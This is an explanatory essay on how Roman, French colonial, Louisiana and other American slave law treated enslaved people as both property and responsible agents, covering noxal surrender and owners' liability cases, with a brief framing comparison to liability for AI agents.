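# How courts treated slaves as both property and responsible agents, and what this suggests for AI agents

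## What did it mean in law for a human being to be property?

Slave law governed what owners could do with enslaved people and the legal consequences of what enslaved people did themselves. In ancient Rome, the French colonies and the American South, lawyers classed slaves as property, which an owner could sell, rent out or lose to a creditor. But enslaved people also kept shops, lent money, injured passers-by, stole and witnessed crimes. Courts had to decide who should pay, whom to punish and whom to believe, and property rules developed for land and livestock were little help.

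A small debt on the Bay of Naples shows how ordinary the difficulty was. In June of AD 37 Gaius Novius Eunus, a grain speculator at the port of Puteoli, borrowed 10,000 sesterces from a lender named Hesychus against a store of wheat, chickpeas and lentils. He borrowed 3,000 more in July, but his business went badly. On 15 September 39 he still owed 1,250 to Hesychus, who was then a slave of the emperor Caligula. Eunus wrote a promise on a wax tablet to pay by 1 November, with a penalty of 20 sesterces for every day he was late, and swore to it by Jupiter, the deified Augustus and Caligula's guardian spirit. The commentary in Judaism and Rome's *An oath sworn to Jupiter (TPSulp 68)* (2022) describes Hesychus as a freedman, but the Latin has the usual abbreviation for *servus*, slave, both where Eunus admits the debt and where he repeats the promise.

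So a free man bound himself by oath to another man's property. Hesychus had made the loan and could take the repayment, but the debt belonged to the emperor, because under Roman law a master acquired whatever his slave acquired. Slaves also collected money for towns. Nearby Pompeii owned a slave, Privatus, who collected the sums due for the public pasture, and one of his receipts, for 1,675 sesterces, survives. In the translation printed in *Pompeii*, he writes in the first person, as "I, Privatus, slave of the colony".

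Lawyers who write about artificial intelligence have returned to slave law because AI systems are also property that can act with some independence, and someone has to be held responsible for the harm they do. Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, sees Roman slave law as an earlier attempt to solve the same problem, and adds that slavery was immoral and that studying its rules does not defend it. Whether or not the comparison is useful, Hesychus and Privatus were persons, and the law wronged them by classing them as things.

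### Being able to act and having standing in law

Hesychus could judge a risk, demand security and count money, but his bargains created no rights of his own. Lawyers have two terms for what he lacked. A *legal person* is anyone or anything that the law allows to hold rights or owe duties in its own name. *Legal capacity* is the power to do acts the law recognises, such as making a contract, owning property, suing or testifying. Deibel describes legal personhood as a bundle of such capacities, and an entity can hold some of them without the rest.

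Legal recognition and actual ability differ in other cases too. A newborn can inherit a house years before she can sign anything, and a trading company can own ships without having a mind. Conversely, a married woman in eighteenth-century England could bargain as well as her husband, but *Chattel* (Wilson, 2021) explains that at common law she could not make a contract in her own name, leave a will or sue without him, and she lost control of her personal property. Lawyers did not for that reason class her as his property. Having very little legal capacity is therefore different from being owned. A slave had almost no legal capacity and was also something over which other people held rights.

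The usual English word for property of this kind is *chattel*, meaning movable property, such as a horse or a tool, that an owner can sell or hire out and a creditor can seize for debt. It was a technical category that also included money, furniture and clothing, though the word is now so closely associated with slavery that it can sound like a term of abuse.

### Slaves under two of Gaius's headings

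*The Institutes of Gaius*, the standard Roman legal textbook, written about AD 160, divides all law into the law of persons, the law of things and the law of actions, meaning lawsuits and their forms. Slaves appear under both persons and things. Justinian's lawyers repeated the division in the sixth century, and Deibel traces its influence into the civil codes of modern Europe.

Gaius first discussed slaves under the law of persons, where he wrote that the main division is between free people and slaves. He also distinguished people who were their own masters from those in someone else's power, and he placed slaves in the second group alongside a citizen's legitimate children. Unlike other property, a slave could become a Roman citizen, provided that the slave was over thirty and a master with full rights freed him in one of the proper forms. A slave whom a master had chained or branded,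 or whom the authorities had convicted of an offence under torture, could gain only the lowest grade of freedom and could never live within a hundred miles of Rome. Because a man's conduct as a slave could limit his rights once he was freed, Roman legislators clearly regarded that conduct as his own.

Slaves appear again in the second book, under things. Gaius's examples of things that can be touched are land, a slave, clothing, gold and silver. His list of property transferred by mancipation, a formal sale, puts slaves between Italian land and domestic animals. He also uses a slave to illustrate how someone claims a thing before a magistrate. The claimant takes hold of the slave and declares that "this slave belongs to me".

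Gaius reports Roman rules against cruelty to slaves, but he justifies them as limits on owners rather than by treating the slave as a person. Under the emperor Antoninus Pius, an owner who killed his own slave without good reason was as liable as if he had killed somebody else's, and governors could compel an intolerably cruel master to sell his slaves, who then belonged to someone else. Gaius says that people should not misuse their rights, and that the same principle is why the law stops spendthrifts from managing their own property.

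*Due Process, Equality, and Slavery in Later Roman Law* translates the jurist Ulpian, writing some decades later, as saying that slaves are not persons under civil law, though their position under natural law is different. Another passage in the same collection says that under natural law everyone was originally free, and that slavery came later through customs shared by all nations. Much of the apparent contradiction between Ulpian and Gaius comes from their wording. Gaius uses *persona* to mean little more than a human being of one status or another, while Ulpian was writing about legal standing, and his Latin means roughly that slaves count as nobody.

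### Rome, France, Louisiana and the common-law states

Most of the Roman evidence comes from jurists of the first three centuries AD, much of it through the *Digest*, an anthology of their writings that the emperor Justinian published in 533. The most important official in it is the praetor, a magistrate who served for a year and oversaw civil lawsuits. His edict set out the claims he would allow to go to trial. Gaius gives the highest authority to the edicts of Rome's two praetors, one of whom handled cases involving foreigners, and of the curule aediles, the magistrates in charge of the markets. A praetor could not let a creditor sue a slave, but he could let the creditor sue the slave's owner, and much of the Roman law about slaves' dealings grew out of claims granted in this way.

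France put its colonial slave law into a single royal edict, the Code Noir, which Louis XIV issued in 1685 for the Caribbean islands. Wilson contrasts the French and Spanish colonies, where an enslaved person was a kind of inferior subject who could sometimes call on the king's protection, with the English colonies, where an enslaved person was a special kind of property. The contrast is less clear for the French colonies, because the Code Noir ordered owners to baptise and feed their slaves but also classed them as movable property for the purposes of inheritance and debt.

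Louisiana received its own version of the edict in 1724. After the United States bought the territory in 1803, Louisiana's legislators kept to the civil-law tradition and enacted codes in 1808 and 1825 that drew on French, Spanish and Roman models. The 1825 code defined a slave as one who is in the power of a master, a definition Gaius would have recognised. Its drafters classed slaves, like land, as immovables.

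The other slave states took their law from England, which had no law of slavery. Colonial lawyers had to choose how to classify enslaved people, but Wilson argues that the gap caused them little trouble. English law had established categories for property, and the colonists fitted enslaved people into those.

The law could class slaves as real property, which mostly meant land, or as chattels, and a good deal of money depended on the choice. When a landowner died in debt, his land went to his heirs free of the claims of ordinary creditors, but those creditors could seize his chattels. A family could also entail land, so that no heir could sell it or break it up. Classing slaves as land therefore made them harder for creditors to seize, but it also made it harder for a planter to borrow against them. As chattels, they were good security for a loan, and an owner could separate them from one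 estate and send them to another on the frontier.

Colonies differed on whether slaves were real property, like land, or chattels, like movable goods. Higginbotham and Kopytoff, in *Property First, Humanity Second* (1989), a study of Virginia's civil law, note that the Virginia legislature declared slaves real property in the first half of the eighteenth century because widows had different rights of inheritance in land and in goods. South Carolina's colonists treated slaves as chattels from the start, by custom, and wrote the practice into their Negro Act of 1740. By Wilson's account, they wanted easy sales and more credit from British merchants. The classification determined who would get a slave when his owner died or went bankrupt, and did not depend on what sort of being a slave was.

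In the 1790s John Phillips, a South Carolina lawyer, kept a handwritten book of legal forms. Wilson found a page on which he had copied out the pleadings for trover, a suit against someone who has wrongfully kept one's goods. The goods were a "Negro woman Slave". Phillips later struck out those words and wrote "iron gray horse" above or beside them, so that the form could be used to sue over a horse. Wilson thinks colonists who made such comparisons believed people and horses were alike in law but not otherwise, and could move between the two ways of thinking without much discomfort.

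### The "mixed character" of slaves

By then the double classification had also become a question about seats in Congress. The Constitution that the Philadelphia convention proposed in 1787 counted three-fifths of a state's slaves when setting its share of House seats and of direct taxes. Critics objected that slaves were property, and so should count toward taxes, which were based on wealth, but not toward representation, which was based on people. *The Federalist 54* took up this objection on 12 February 1788. James Madison probably wrote the essay, which appeared under Publius, the pen name of the Constitution's best-known defenders. It presents the reply as the argument of an imagined Southerner.

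Federalist No. 54 presents the argument of a Southerner who denies that slaves are merely property. He concedes that a slave must work for a master, can be sold, and can be confined or beaten at any time at another man's "capricious will", and so may seem to rank with the animals. But he argues that the law also treats the slave as "a moral person", because it protects the slave's life and limbs against everyone, including the master, and punishes the slave for violence against others. The Southerner concludes that slaves have a "mixt character of persons and of property" and that the Constitution is right to count them accordingly.

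Half of this proof of personhood is that the state can try and punish the slave, which makes him a member of society. Publius's Southerner calls the mixed character the slaves' "true character", but oddly, his only ground is that the laws have given it to them. He also concedes that if the laws restored the rights they had taken away, nobody could refuse black people an equal share of representation, so he knew that legislators had created the mixture. It also benefited his side, since the additional seats went to states whose slaves could not vote. Publius, speaking again for himself, found the reasoning "a little strained in some points" but accepted the compromise.

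Knowing that a slave was both property and a person does not tell a judge which rule to apply. The sociologist Orlando Patterson found the word *property* similarly unhelpful in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), a comparison of slave societies across the world. As Higginbotham and Kopytoff summarise his argument, calling a person property means only that others have rights over him, without specifying which rights, and others have rights over many free people too. Patterson's example is the American husband, whose wife has claims on his labour and earnings. People avoid calling him her property mainly because it sounds ghastly. Defining slavery therefore requires listing the particular rights that owners held over slaves and that nobody held over anyone else.

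Gaius describes many of the rules that made a slave property in Rome. A master could sell his slave by the same ceremony as an ox, and he took whatever the slave acquired. The slave could not marry, and a slave woman's children were generally slaves. But some of the rules that look most like ownership also applied to free people. A citizen's grown son who was still in his father's power generally could not own anything either. Patterson argues that people can have property claims over others who are not slaves, and Rome supports this at least as well as his example of American divorce.

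Higginbotham and Kopytoff accept it as a way of comparing societies but think it misses something important within any one society. Virginians before the Civil War regarded an owner's rights over a slave as property, but not a husband's rights over his wife or a father's over his child. Courts therefore started from property law when they dealt with slaves. The owner could claim every right that lawyers in England and Virginia had developed over the centuries for land and goods, and courts either applied those rights unchanged or adjusted them to protect his interests. Family disputes involved different presumptions and kinds of lawsuit. A judge who thought the rule for horses did not suit a human being had to find a reason to depart from it, and historians still disagree about what counted as a reason.

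## Could an owner hand over the slave instead of paying for the harm?

Under Roman law, an owner who was sued over a slave's wrongdoing and lost could either pay the damages or give the slave to the victim. This applied, for example, when a slave stole a neighbour's silver or knocked him down in the street. Lawyers call the claim a *noxal action* and the handing over *noxal surrender*. Nearly the same rule applied to livestock, though the jurists gave different reasons for it. An owner whose mule kicked somebody could also pay or hand over the mule.

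### How a claim ran

The owner had this choice only if the slave had committed a *delict*, a wrong for which the victim can claim money apart from any criminal punishment. Gaius gives theft and outrage (an assault or insult) as examples. Debts that a slave ran up fell under separate rules. The noxal action for theft dated from the Twelve Tables, Rome's first written code, from about 450 BC. A later statute, the *lex Aquilia*, provided the action for damage to property, and the praetor's edict added actions for outrage and robbery.

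The victim sued whoever owned the slave at the time of the lawsuit, provided that the owner had the slave in his power. Most of the detail survives in the ninth book of the *Digest*, which Scott (1932) translated into English in *The Digest or Pandects*. Ulpian explains that having a slave in one's power meant being able to produce him, so an owner whose slave had run away did not have to answer the claim. An owner who had lent his slave to a friend did have to answer it, because he could get the slave back. If an owner denied having the slave, the praetor let the victim choose between making the owner swear an oath and going to trial for the full damages, in which case the owner could not hand over the slave instead of paying. An owner who had got rid of the slave to avoid the claim could also lose the right to surrender him.

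An owner could refuse to defend the slave and hand him over at once. If the owner defended the case and lost, the judge set the damages, and the owner then chose whether to pay them or surrender the slave. Once the case was under way, he had to surrender the whole slave, so a man with a half share could not avoid paying by offering only his half. The victim became the new owner. By Justinian's time, a surrendered slave who raised enough money to compensate for the harm could ask the praetor to free him, even if his new master objected.

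Liability moved with the slave. Suppose that a slave named Stichus steals a cup while Titius owns him, and Titius then sells him to Seius. The victim now sues Seius, who had nothing to do with the theft. If Titius had freed Stichus instead, the victim would have sued Stichus himself, and the noxal action would have ended. Gaius adds that if a free man did some harm and later became a slave, his new master faced the claim. If the victim himself bought Stichus, he had nobody left to sue, because no legal obligation could exist between a master and a person in his power. The jurists disagreed over whether the claim revived when the victim sold Stichus again, and Gaius's school held that it did not.

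The rule on manumission shows most clearly how the jurists saw the slave. Once Stichus was freed, the victim could sue him for what he had done as a slave, without having to prove anything new. The jurists must have thought that the wrong was the slave's own from the start, and that the owner answered for it only while nobody could sue the slave.

A slave's death usually ended the owner's liability. According to the jurist Julian, the owner owed nothing if the slave died before the parties had formally put their dispute to a judge. Gaius records that an owner who had already lost the case could satisfy the judgment by handing over the slave's body, if the slave had died a natural death.

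### Owners who could have stopped it

An owner who knew about the wrong could not choose to surrender the slave and owed the full damages. In Scott's translation, Ulpian says that an owner counted as knowing only if he could have prevented the act and failed to do so. The jurist Paul gives the example of a master who sees his slave injure somebody across a river. The master cannot prevent the injury, so he keeps the right to surrender the slave.

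An owner who stood by was liable for his own wrong, and he remained liable even if he sold or freed the slave, or if the slave died. When the owner himself died, the liability did not pass to his heir.

The jurists disagreed about whether the slave was also to blame. Ulpian reports that Celsus, an earlier jurist, excused a slave who had done harm on his master's orders, at least under the lex Aquilia, because the slave would have died for refusing. Celsus read the Twelve Tables, however, as requiring slaves to disobey such orders. Ulpian preferred Julian's view that the owner's liability was an extra burden and did not excuse the slave. He also asked how anyone could excuse a slave whose master had merely failed to stop him. A victim could therefore sue over either the owner's fault or the slave's, but could collect only one penalty.

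### The mule and the bear

The Twelve Tables also made the owner of a four-footed animal pay for the damage it did or give up the animal. In a case from the jurist Alfenus, preserved in the *Digest*, a groom brought a horse to an inn, where it sniffed at a mule. The mule lashed out and broke the groom's leg, and Alfenus advised that the groom could sue the mule's owner. As with slaves, the claim followed the animal to a new owner and lapsed if the animal died early enough.

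Ulpian's explanation of the action for damage done by animals, however, would not work for a slave. He wrote that an animal lacks reason and so cannot do wrong, which is why the action covers damage without wrongdoing. The jurists still had to separate the animal's own outbursts from accidents and from drivers' carelessness, which they did by asking whether the animal had acted against its nature. If a horse kicked someone who was patting it, the owner was liable. If it kicked because someone had hurt it, the claim was against that person. Nobody could use the action over an escaped bear, since bears are naturally fierce, and in any case a man stopped owning a bear once it got away.

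The jurists asked whether a slave had committed a theft, an outrage or some other delict, as they would have asked about a free man. They held that a slave, unlike a mule, could do wrong, but they let owners hand over either one instead of paying for the harm.

### Why was the owner liable at all?

Gaius argues that surrender is fair because an owner should not lose more than the slave himself over the slave's misdeed. He gives a reason for limiting the owner's loss, but assumes without argument that the owner should lose something.

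The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *Early Forms of Liability*, the first lecture of *The Common Law* (1881), thought that this explanation had the history backwards and that surrender came before payment. In his account, the victim originally wanted revenge on the slave or animal that had hurt him, and the owner paid to prevent it. Holmes's best evidence is that the victim sued whoever owned the slave at the time of the suit. If early lawmakers had been concerned with an owner's carelessness, they would have held liable whoever had charge of the slave when the harm happened. The rule about the dead body also makes more sense as a relic of vengeance than as compensation. Holmes adds that, according to Ulpian's report of Celsus, the oldest law let an owner surrender the slave even if he had known of the wrong.

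The historian W. W. Buckland accepted that the system began in private vengeance. But in *Delicts by Slaves* (1908), a chapter of *The Roman Law of Slavery*, he pointed out that the classical jurists show no sign of knowing this history and did not rely on it when they worked out the rules. By their time, surrender had become just another way of compensating the victim. Morris (1982), in *As If the Injury Was Effected by the Natural Elements of Air*, a study of masters' liability in the American South, reports Buckland's further suggestion that the master may have been liable as the slave's *defensor*, or representative, because nobody could bring a civil suit against a slave.

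Buckland's suggestion fits the rule on manumission well, because the master stops being liable as soon as the victim can sue the former slave. It fits the case of the mule less well, because nobody could ever sue a mule. It also doesn't explain why a representative could end the case by handing over the person he represented.

Holmes's history explains the Roman rules better than another possible basis Morris offers, that owners had a duty to control their slaves and paid when they failed. A modern lawyer would probably defend the rule Morris's way, and a duty of control does fit the owner who stood by and watched. But it doesn't explain why Seius is liable for a theft Stichus committed a month before Seius bought him, while Titius, who had charge of Stichus at the time, owes nothing unless he knew of it.

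### What the victim lost

Call the damages D and the market value of the slave V. An owner who cares only about money will choose whichever costs him less:

owner's cost = the smaller of D and V

If a slave is worth 900 sesterces and the damages are 600, the owner pays them and keeps the slave, and the victim recovers everything. If the damages are 1,500, the owner hands over the slave and loses 900. The victim gets a slave worth 900 but is still 600 short and has no further claim on the owner. Other victims could do worse, because when several people sued over the same slave, he went to the first to obtain judgment, and the others could not enforce their judgments against the old owner.

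The limit also affects how much an owner will do to prevent harm. Suppose this slave, left alone with a brazier, has a one in ten chance of carelessly burning down a neighbour's barn worth 1,500. The expected harm is 150, but the owner's expected cost is only 90. Paying someone 120 to watch the fire would prevent more harm than it cost, but the owner saves money by not doing it. With a slave worth 300, his expected cost falls to 30, so the rule gives an owner some reason to put his cheapest slaves to his most dangerous work. The exception for owners who knew does little to correct this, because it applied to wrongs that an owner knew of and could have stopped, and this owner has only taken a risk.

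But ordinary theft carried double damages, so a slave who stole goods worth 600 exposed his owner to a judgment for 1,200. The owner would then surrender the slave, who was worth only 900, and the victim would receive more than he had lost. A slave with a record of theft, though, was unlikely to sell for the full 900. Paul, discussing a case between co-owners, speaks of "the surrender of a worthless slave" in Scott's translation. The calculation also omits the effect on the enslaved person, who passed into the power of someone he had robbed or injured.

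### The angry slave and the haystack

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law that the rabbis compiled in about AD 200, contains an argument for making the owner pay nothing. It appears in a dispute between the Sadducees and the Pharisees, two Jewish parties from before the Romans destroyed the Temple in AD 70. In the translation in Posen Library's *Pharisees and Sadducees Debate Halakhah*, the Sadducees complain that the Pharisees make an owner liable for harm done by his ox or donkey but not for harm done by his slave. They argue that he should be liable for both, and especially for the slave, because he has a duty to see that his slave keeps the commandments and no such duty for his ox.

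The Pharisees answer that a slave, unlike an ox, has understanding. If owners had to pay for harm done by their slaves, a slave whose master had angered him could burn another person's stack of grain and make his master pay for it.

This is poor evidence for what the Sadducees believed because, as the editors at Posen Library note, the rabbis wrote the Sadducees' complaints for them and always gave the Pharisees the last word. The Pharisees still have a good point, which is missing from the brazier example. In that example, the slave is a source of risk that the owner can reduce by spending money. But a slave with a grievance can also work out what his acts will cost his master, and the more the master has to pay, the more damage the slave can do to him.

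Noxal surrender partly addresses this objection. A Roman slave worth 900 who burned a stack worth 1,500 out of spite could cost his master 900 at most, the same amount the master would lose if the slave ran away for good. The owner of the stack would at least get the slave, whereas under the Pharisees' rule he gets nothing from the master. The Pharisees exempted the master because they took the slave's understanding seriously, but the loss then fell on a neighbour who had no part in the quarrel.

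### Louisiana

The Roman rule reached the United States through Louisiana. The colony's Code Noir stayed in force until 1803, according to BlackPast's *Black Code of Louisiana*. Morris says the state's later Civil Code followed the Code Noir, which he mistakenly calls Napoleonic. He compares the Civil Code's provision for surrendering a slave to the Roman one.

Article 180 of the Civil Code, in an 1838 edition, made the master liable for all the damage his slave caused by an "offence or quasi-offence", which covered both crimes and torts. This liability was in addition to any punishment of the slave. Article 181 let the master end this liability by handing the slave over to the injured person within three days of the judgment.

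In Louisiana, the victim could not keep the surrendered slave, as he could in Rome, but had to sell him at public auction, take the damages and costs out of the price, and return any surplus to the master. If the price fell short, the master owed nothing more. If the slave sold for 900 and the damages were 1,500, the victim was still 600 short, as in Rome, but he received cash. The master lost the right to abandon the slave only if the victim proved that the master had ordered the wrong. On the wording of the article, a master who stood by and watched could therefore still limit his loss, while a Roman owner could not.

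The Louisiana Supreme Court read the owner's liability broadly. In *Moffat v. Vion* (1833), it held that the victim of a theft or robbery by a slave could sue the owner without first getting the slave convicted. The judges thought the law before the Code may have required a conviction.

In *Gaillardet v. Demaries* (1841), a hired slave drove a dray, a heavy cart, into the plaintiff's gig, smashing it and injuring the plaintiff's servant. The plaintiff sued the hirer, who argued that the Code made only the owner liable. According to Morris, the court allowed a claim against either of them. The owner was liable whether or not the slave was acting under his authority, as this was "one of the burthens of this species of property". The hirer was liable only for the slave's carelessness or lack of skill in the work he was hired to do, and not for deliberate wrongs. Since article 181 gave the right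 of abandonment to the master, a hirer who lost presumably had to pay in full.

In *Boulard v. Calhoun* (1858), Justice Buchanan was uneasy with the rule. A group of white men, including overseers employed by the planter Meredith Calhoun, decided to drive out Antoinette Boulard, whom they accused of trading illegally with slaves. Under their direction, Calhoun's slaves emptied her house, put her and her belongings on a flatboat, set it adrift on the Red River and burned the house down. Calhoun had tried to talk the leaders out of it. Buchanan held him liable anyway because the Code required it, but refused to add vindictive damages, which are meant to punish. He wrote that awarding them against an owner who had taken no part would "constantly expose the master to ruin by the acts of a vicious slave".

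The Pharisees had worried about the same thing, but that worry hardly fits these facts, since white men had planned and led the attack. Buchanan was concerned about owners who were not at fault, but he did not extend that concern to the ordinary damages the Code required. Two years later, in *Maille v. Blas*, he and Justice Voorhies held an owner liable for the value of another owner's slave, whom his own slave had killed in a fight. Chief Justice Merrick dissented because he thought the court should ask whether the dead man had brought the injury on himself, as it would have in a railway accident case.

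Abandonment also protected a planter like Calhoun less than it protected someone who owned a single slave. If ten slaves worth 900 each took part in a raid, their master would have to give up all ten, worth 9,000 in total, to escape the judgment. Articles 180 and 181 did not limit this loss, but the Roman praetor had done so in cases of theft. When several slaves of one household stole together, the victim could recover only what he would have received if one free man had committed the theft.

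## Why did most American courts leave people harmed by slaves unpaid?

If a slave burned down someone's barn in Louisiana, the victim could collect damages from the slave's owner, at least up to the slave's value. In the other slave states, the victim usually collected nothing unless the slave's owner had ordered or approved the fire. The victim could not sue the slave, who had nothing to pay with anyway. Judges in those states worked with the common law, which had no rule for slaves, so they looked for the most similar situation it did cover.

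### Cattle, dogs and servants

Morris describes three comparisons open to the courts. A farmer had to pay for crops that his straying cattle trampled, however careful he had been, because he had a duty to fence the cattle in. This is *strict liability*, meaning that a person must pay even if he was not at fault. The owner of a dog was liable only if he knew that this particular dog was vicious. An employer was liable for damage a servant did through carelessness or lack of skill at work, but not for a deliberate wrong he had neither ordered nor approved. Lawyers call an employer's liability *vicarious* because he answers for someone else's wrong because of their relationship.

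The cattle rule would have paid victims the most, but it treated the slave as an unreasoning animal, and a state that saw slaves that way would have had trouble explaining why it punished them for crimes. In *Campbell v. Staiert* (1818), a slave had cut timber on a neighbour's land, and Chief Justice Taylor of North Carolina rejected the comparison with cattle. He wrote that owners had to fence in their cattle but did not have to lock up their slaves, and even if they did, it would be "a monstrous thing" to charge the owners with what their slaves took. The dog rule also left out the slave's responsibility for his own acts.

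The servant rule concerned human beings, but English servants, unlike slaves, were free, had agreed to do the work, and could be sued. If a servant deliberately injured someone, the victim could sue the servant but not the master. When American judges applied this rule to slaves, the victim could sue neither the slave nor the master.

### The fire in Trice's field

The South Carolina judges first faced the problem in *Snee v. Trice* (1802). On a still morning, Trice's slaves took fire into a field they were clearing, as was the custom, and let the fire burn down to embers. Towards midday the wind rose and rekindled the embers while the slaves were elsewhere in the field. The fire destroyed Snee's corn house and the 300 bushels of corn inside. Trice was away from home and heard about it only when he returned. Snee sued him for the value of the corn.

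Judge Elihu Bay told the jury that English servants were careful because they had to answer to their masters for any damage, whereas slaves had nothing to lose that way. If owners had to pay for their slaves' carelessness, he said, they would be "at the mercy of their numerous slaves", who could ruin them whenever they liked. He made an exception for slaves whose work required the public to trust them. An owner had to pay if his slave lost a traveller's horse while running a ferry, injured a horse while shoeing it, embezzled a customer's cloth or took too much grain as a miller's fee. Despite Bay's argument, the jury awarded Snee the full value of his corn.

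According to Bay's report, the judges unanimously set the verdict aside. They called slaves "a headstrong, stubborn race of people" with a will of their own, said an absent owner could not control them, and held that other "salutary checks" worked better than damages. Bay never specified these checks. Morris thinks he may have meant criminal punishment or a private approach to the owner, in which case Snee would have had to rely on Trice's courtesy. In a 1796 case, a court that included Bay had advised white people to complain first to the master if a slave was rude to them, since he would give them satisfaction out of courtesy.

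Bay feared, as the Pharisees had, that an angry slave might burn someone's haystack to make his owner pay. That is a reasonable argument against holding owners liable for deliberate harm, but the judges said that Trice's slaves had not meant to hurt anyone. Higginbotham and Kopytoff, who see the same danger in Virginia, also doubt that many slaves would have known enough law to exploit it. Bay's exceptions weaken his argument too, since a ferryman with a grudge could do damage at least as easily as a field hand. Bay evidently accepted that risk where customers would otherwise have stayed away.

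The judges may never have said any of this. In his report of *Snee v. Trice*, Joseph Brevard also described them as unanimous, but for the opposite rule, that the English law of master and servant did apply to slaves and that an owner was liable for carelessness in work he had ordered or permitted. According to Brevard, they granted a new trial only because they wanted the facts and the law set out more clearly.

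Brevard's version remained unpublished for decades, so Bay's became the law. Justice Nott followed it in *Wingis v. Smith* (1825), although he knew about noxal surrender and discussed the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf's defense of it. Pufendorf argued that a free man would have answered for his own wrongs, so a master who enslaved him, and so made that impossible, should answer for them up to the slave's value. Nott did not reply to this argument, but wrote that the owner's own interest gave better security against careless slaves than liability could. That interest may lead an owner to protect his own barn, but Trice lost nothing when Snee's corn burned.

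In *O'Connell v. Strong* (1838), Judge Butler compared the two reports and preferred Brevard's. Six years earlier, the court had made owners pay for damage done by slaves who commanded schooners carelessly. Butler stated a general rule that an owner was liable for a slave's negligence in any lawful work the owner had authorised, as he would be for another servant's.

Butler's rule would have helped Snee if a jury had found carelessness, but the court did not need it to decide the case. Morris says the servant who had started the fire, a farm worker called Padget, was white. The jury cleared Padget's employer. In *Brown v. Griffin* (1860), the court still said it did not need to consider whether an owner was liable for his slaves' negligence, so Butler may have settled less than he thought.

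### Fifty cents' worth of wood

Even under Butler's rule, owners did not pay for deliberate wrongs they had not authorised. In *Parham v. Blackwelder* (1848), a slave belonging to Elizabeth Blackwelder took her wagon and team onto Amelia Parham's land in North Carolina, cut a load of wood worth fifty cents and hauled it to Blackwelder's yard. The trial judge, Richmond Pearson, told the jury that Blackwelder would not have been liable for a free servant's trespass but was liable for this one, because the slave could not be sued and had been working for her benefit. The jury found for Parham.

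Chief Justice Thomas Ruffin reversed the judgment. He argued that Pearson's reasoning would make an owner liable even if she had stood in the woods forbidding the slave to cut. In Ruffin's view, someone had to be held responsible to deter trespasses, but the criminal law already did this by punishing slaves for some acts that were not crimes when free people committed them. Most free servants were too poor to pay damages, so their victims also went uncompensated. He held an owner liable only if she had ordered the trespass or later approved it, and said the victim's bad luck did not justify collecting from someone "who is as innocent as himself".

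Ruffin was right that a claim against a penniless servant was worth little. But a slave, unlike a servant on low wages, was poor because his owner took everything he earned. Parham might still have won at the new trial Ruffin ordered. The wood had ended up in Blackwelder's yard, and Ruffin accepted that someone who approved of a trespass afterwards and took the benefit was liable.

Nineteen years earlier, Ruffin had written the opinion in *State v. Mann* (1829), which Morris calls the most frequently quoted case on slavery. North Carolina had prosecuted a man for battery on Lydia, an enslaved woman he had hired from her owner. Ruffin held that the hirer had the same authority as an owner and that the courts could not punish either for such an attack, because "the power of the master must be absolute". He admitted that the principle was harsh and that everyone must reject it as a matter of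 moral right.

Absolute liability did not follow logically from the master's absolute power, although Morris thinks it did. When Ruffin called that power absolute, he was describing what a court would let a master do to a slave. A master with an unlimited right to whip his slave could still be asleep, and so unable to control him, when the slave went out to cut wood.

The reasons Ruffin gave in the two cases are harder to reconcile. In *Mann*, lawyers had compared the master to a parent, a tutor and an apprentice's master, whose powers the law restrained. Ruffin replied that there was "no likeness between the cases", because a slave had to obey as if he had no will of his own. In *Parham* he treated the slave as one kind of servant among others, with a will for which the owner was not responsible. Both positions favoured owners, since the first left their power over slaves unrestrained and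 the second saved them money. In *Mann* Ruffin had also defended the master's unlimited power partly by arguing that public safety depended on it. If owners held that power to protect the public, it is odd to call an owner as innocent as the neighbour it failed to protect.

### Judges who disliked the result

In *Wright v. Weatherly* (1835), a Tennessee case, a slave named Andrew had stabbed another named Jerry in a fight, and Jerry died. Jerry's owner sued Andrew's owner for Jerry's market value and won at trial. Justice Nathan Green reversed the judgment. Andrew's owner had not known him to be dangerous, so he was not liable under the dog rule, and a master was not liable for a servant's deliberate attack. Green thought neither comparison suited "an intelligent, moral agent" who had no liabilities of his own because his master owned him. He thought justice required the master, who owned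 both the man and the fruits of his labour, to pay something for the harm the man did. Green asked the legislature to make owners liable up to the slave's value, but he did not think a court could do so.

Alabama's judges reached the same position in *Cawthorn v. Deas* (1835), after slaves had destroyed a man's corn. The trial judge had told the jury that the law treats slaves as always under their master's control, and that the master must therefore pay for their negligence. Justice Thornton reversed the judgment because this instruction could make an owner liable even when the slaves were not working for him. He felt bound to follow the English rule, though he conceded that slavery in Alabama resembled Roman slavery more than English service, and that the rule would leave many victims no better off than if the damage had come from "the natural elements of air, or fire".

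A Mississippi owner escaped liability on worse facts in *Leggett v. Simmons* (1846). He had let his own slave and a slave belonging to another man drink, and he knew that they had been fighting. According to the Mississippi Supreme Court, he went out to them, thought the quarrel was over and returned to his house. In the morning the other man's slave was dead. According to Morris, Justice Thacher called the owner blameworthy for his lack of care but thought he was liable only if he had criminal knowledge of the killing or took part in it.

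### Missouri and Arkansas

Two legislatures gave victims a claim. Under the Missouri statute described in *Stratton v. Harriman* (1857), a person injured by certain crimes that a slave committed could sue the owner for damages up to the slave's value. The judges read the list of crimes very strictly. In that case, a slave named John had burned Thomas Licklider's barn at night with another man's stallion inside. The stallion was worth 300 dollars, but its owner recovered nothing because the judges reasoned that the crime was burning a barn, and the barn belonged to Licklider.

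Arkansas also made owners liable for listed offences, but without Missouri's limit on the amount. Another provision, according to Morris, let an owner settle with the victim of a minor offence and punish the slave himself, without a trial. In *McConnell v. Hardeman* (1854), a slave had taken a man's horse. The statutes covered killing, maiming or poisoning a neighbour's animals, but not riding off on one, so the slave's owner owed nothing. Chief Justice Watkins suggested that the legislature make owners liable for all their slaves' trespasses, up to the value of the slave.

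Missouri's judges also defended the owner's immunity in general terms. According to the record in *Ewing v. Thompson* (1850), Ewing sent his slave Anderson to work on a county road, as the law required. The road overseer released Anderson late on Saturday morning, and at twilight Anderson killed Thompson's slave Henry in a fight at a steamboat landing. Thompson sued as if Ewing had let a dangerous animal loose, and won at trial.

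In *Ewing v. Thompson*, Justice William Napton reversed the judgment, reasoning that a slave was a responsible moral agent and that Missouri law did not give a master enough power to prevent the slave's crimes. Ewing could not kill his slave Anderson or pen him up like a savage bull. "The power of the master being limited, his responsibility is proportioned accordingly," Napton wrote. He thought Roman masters had owed more because they had more power.

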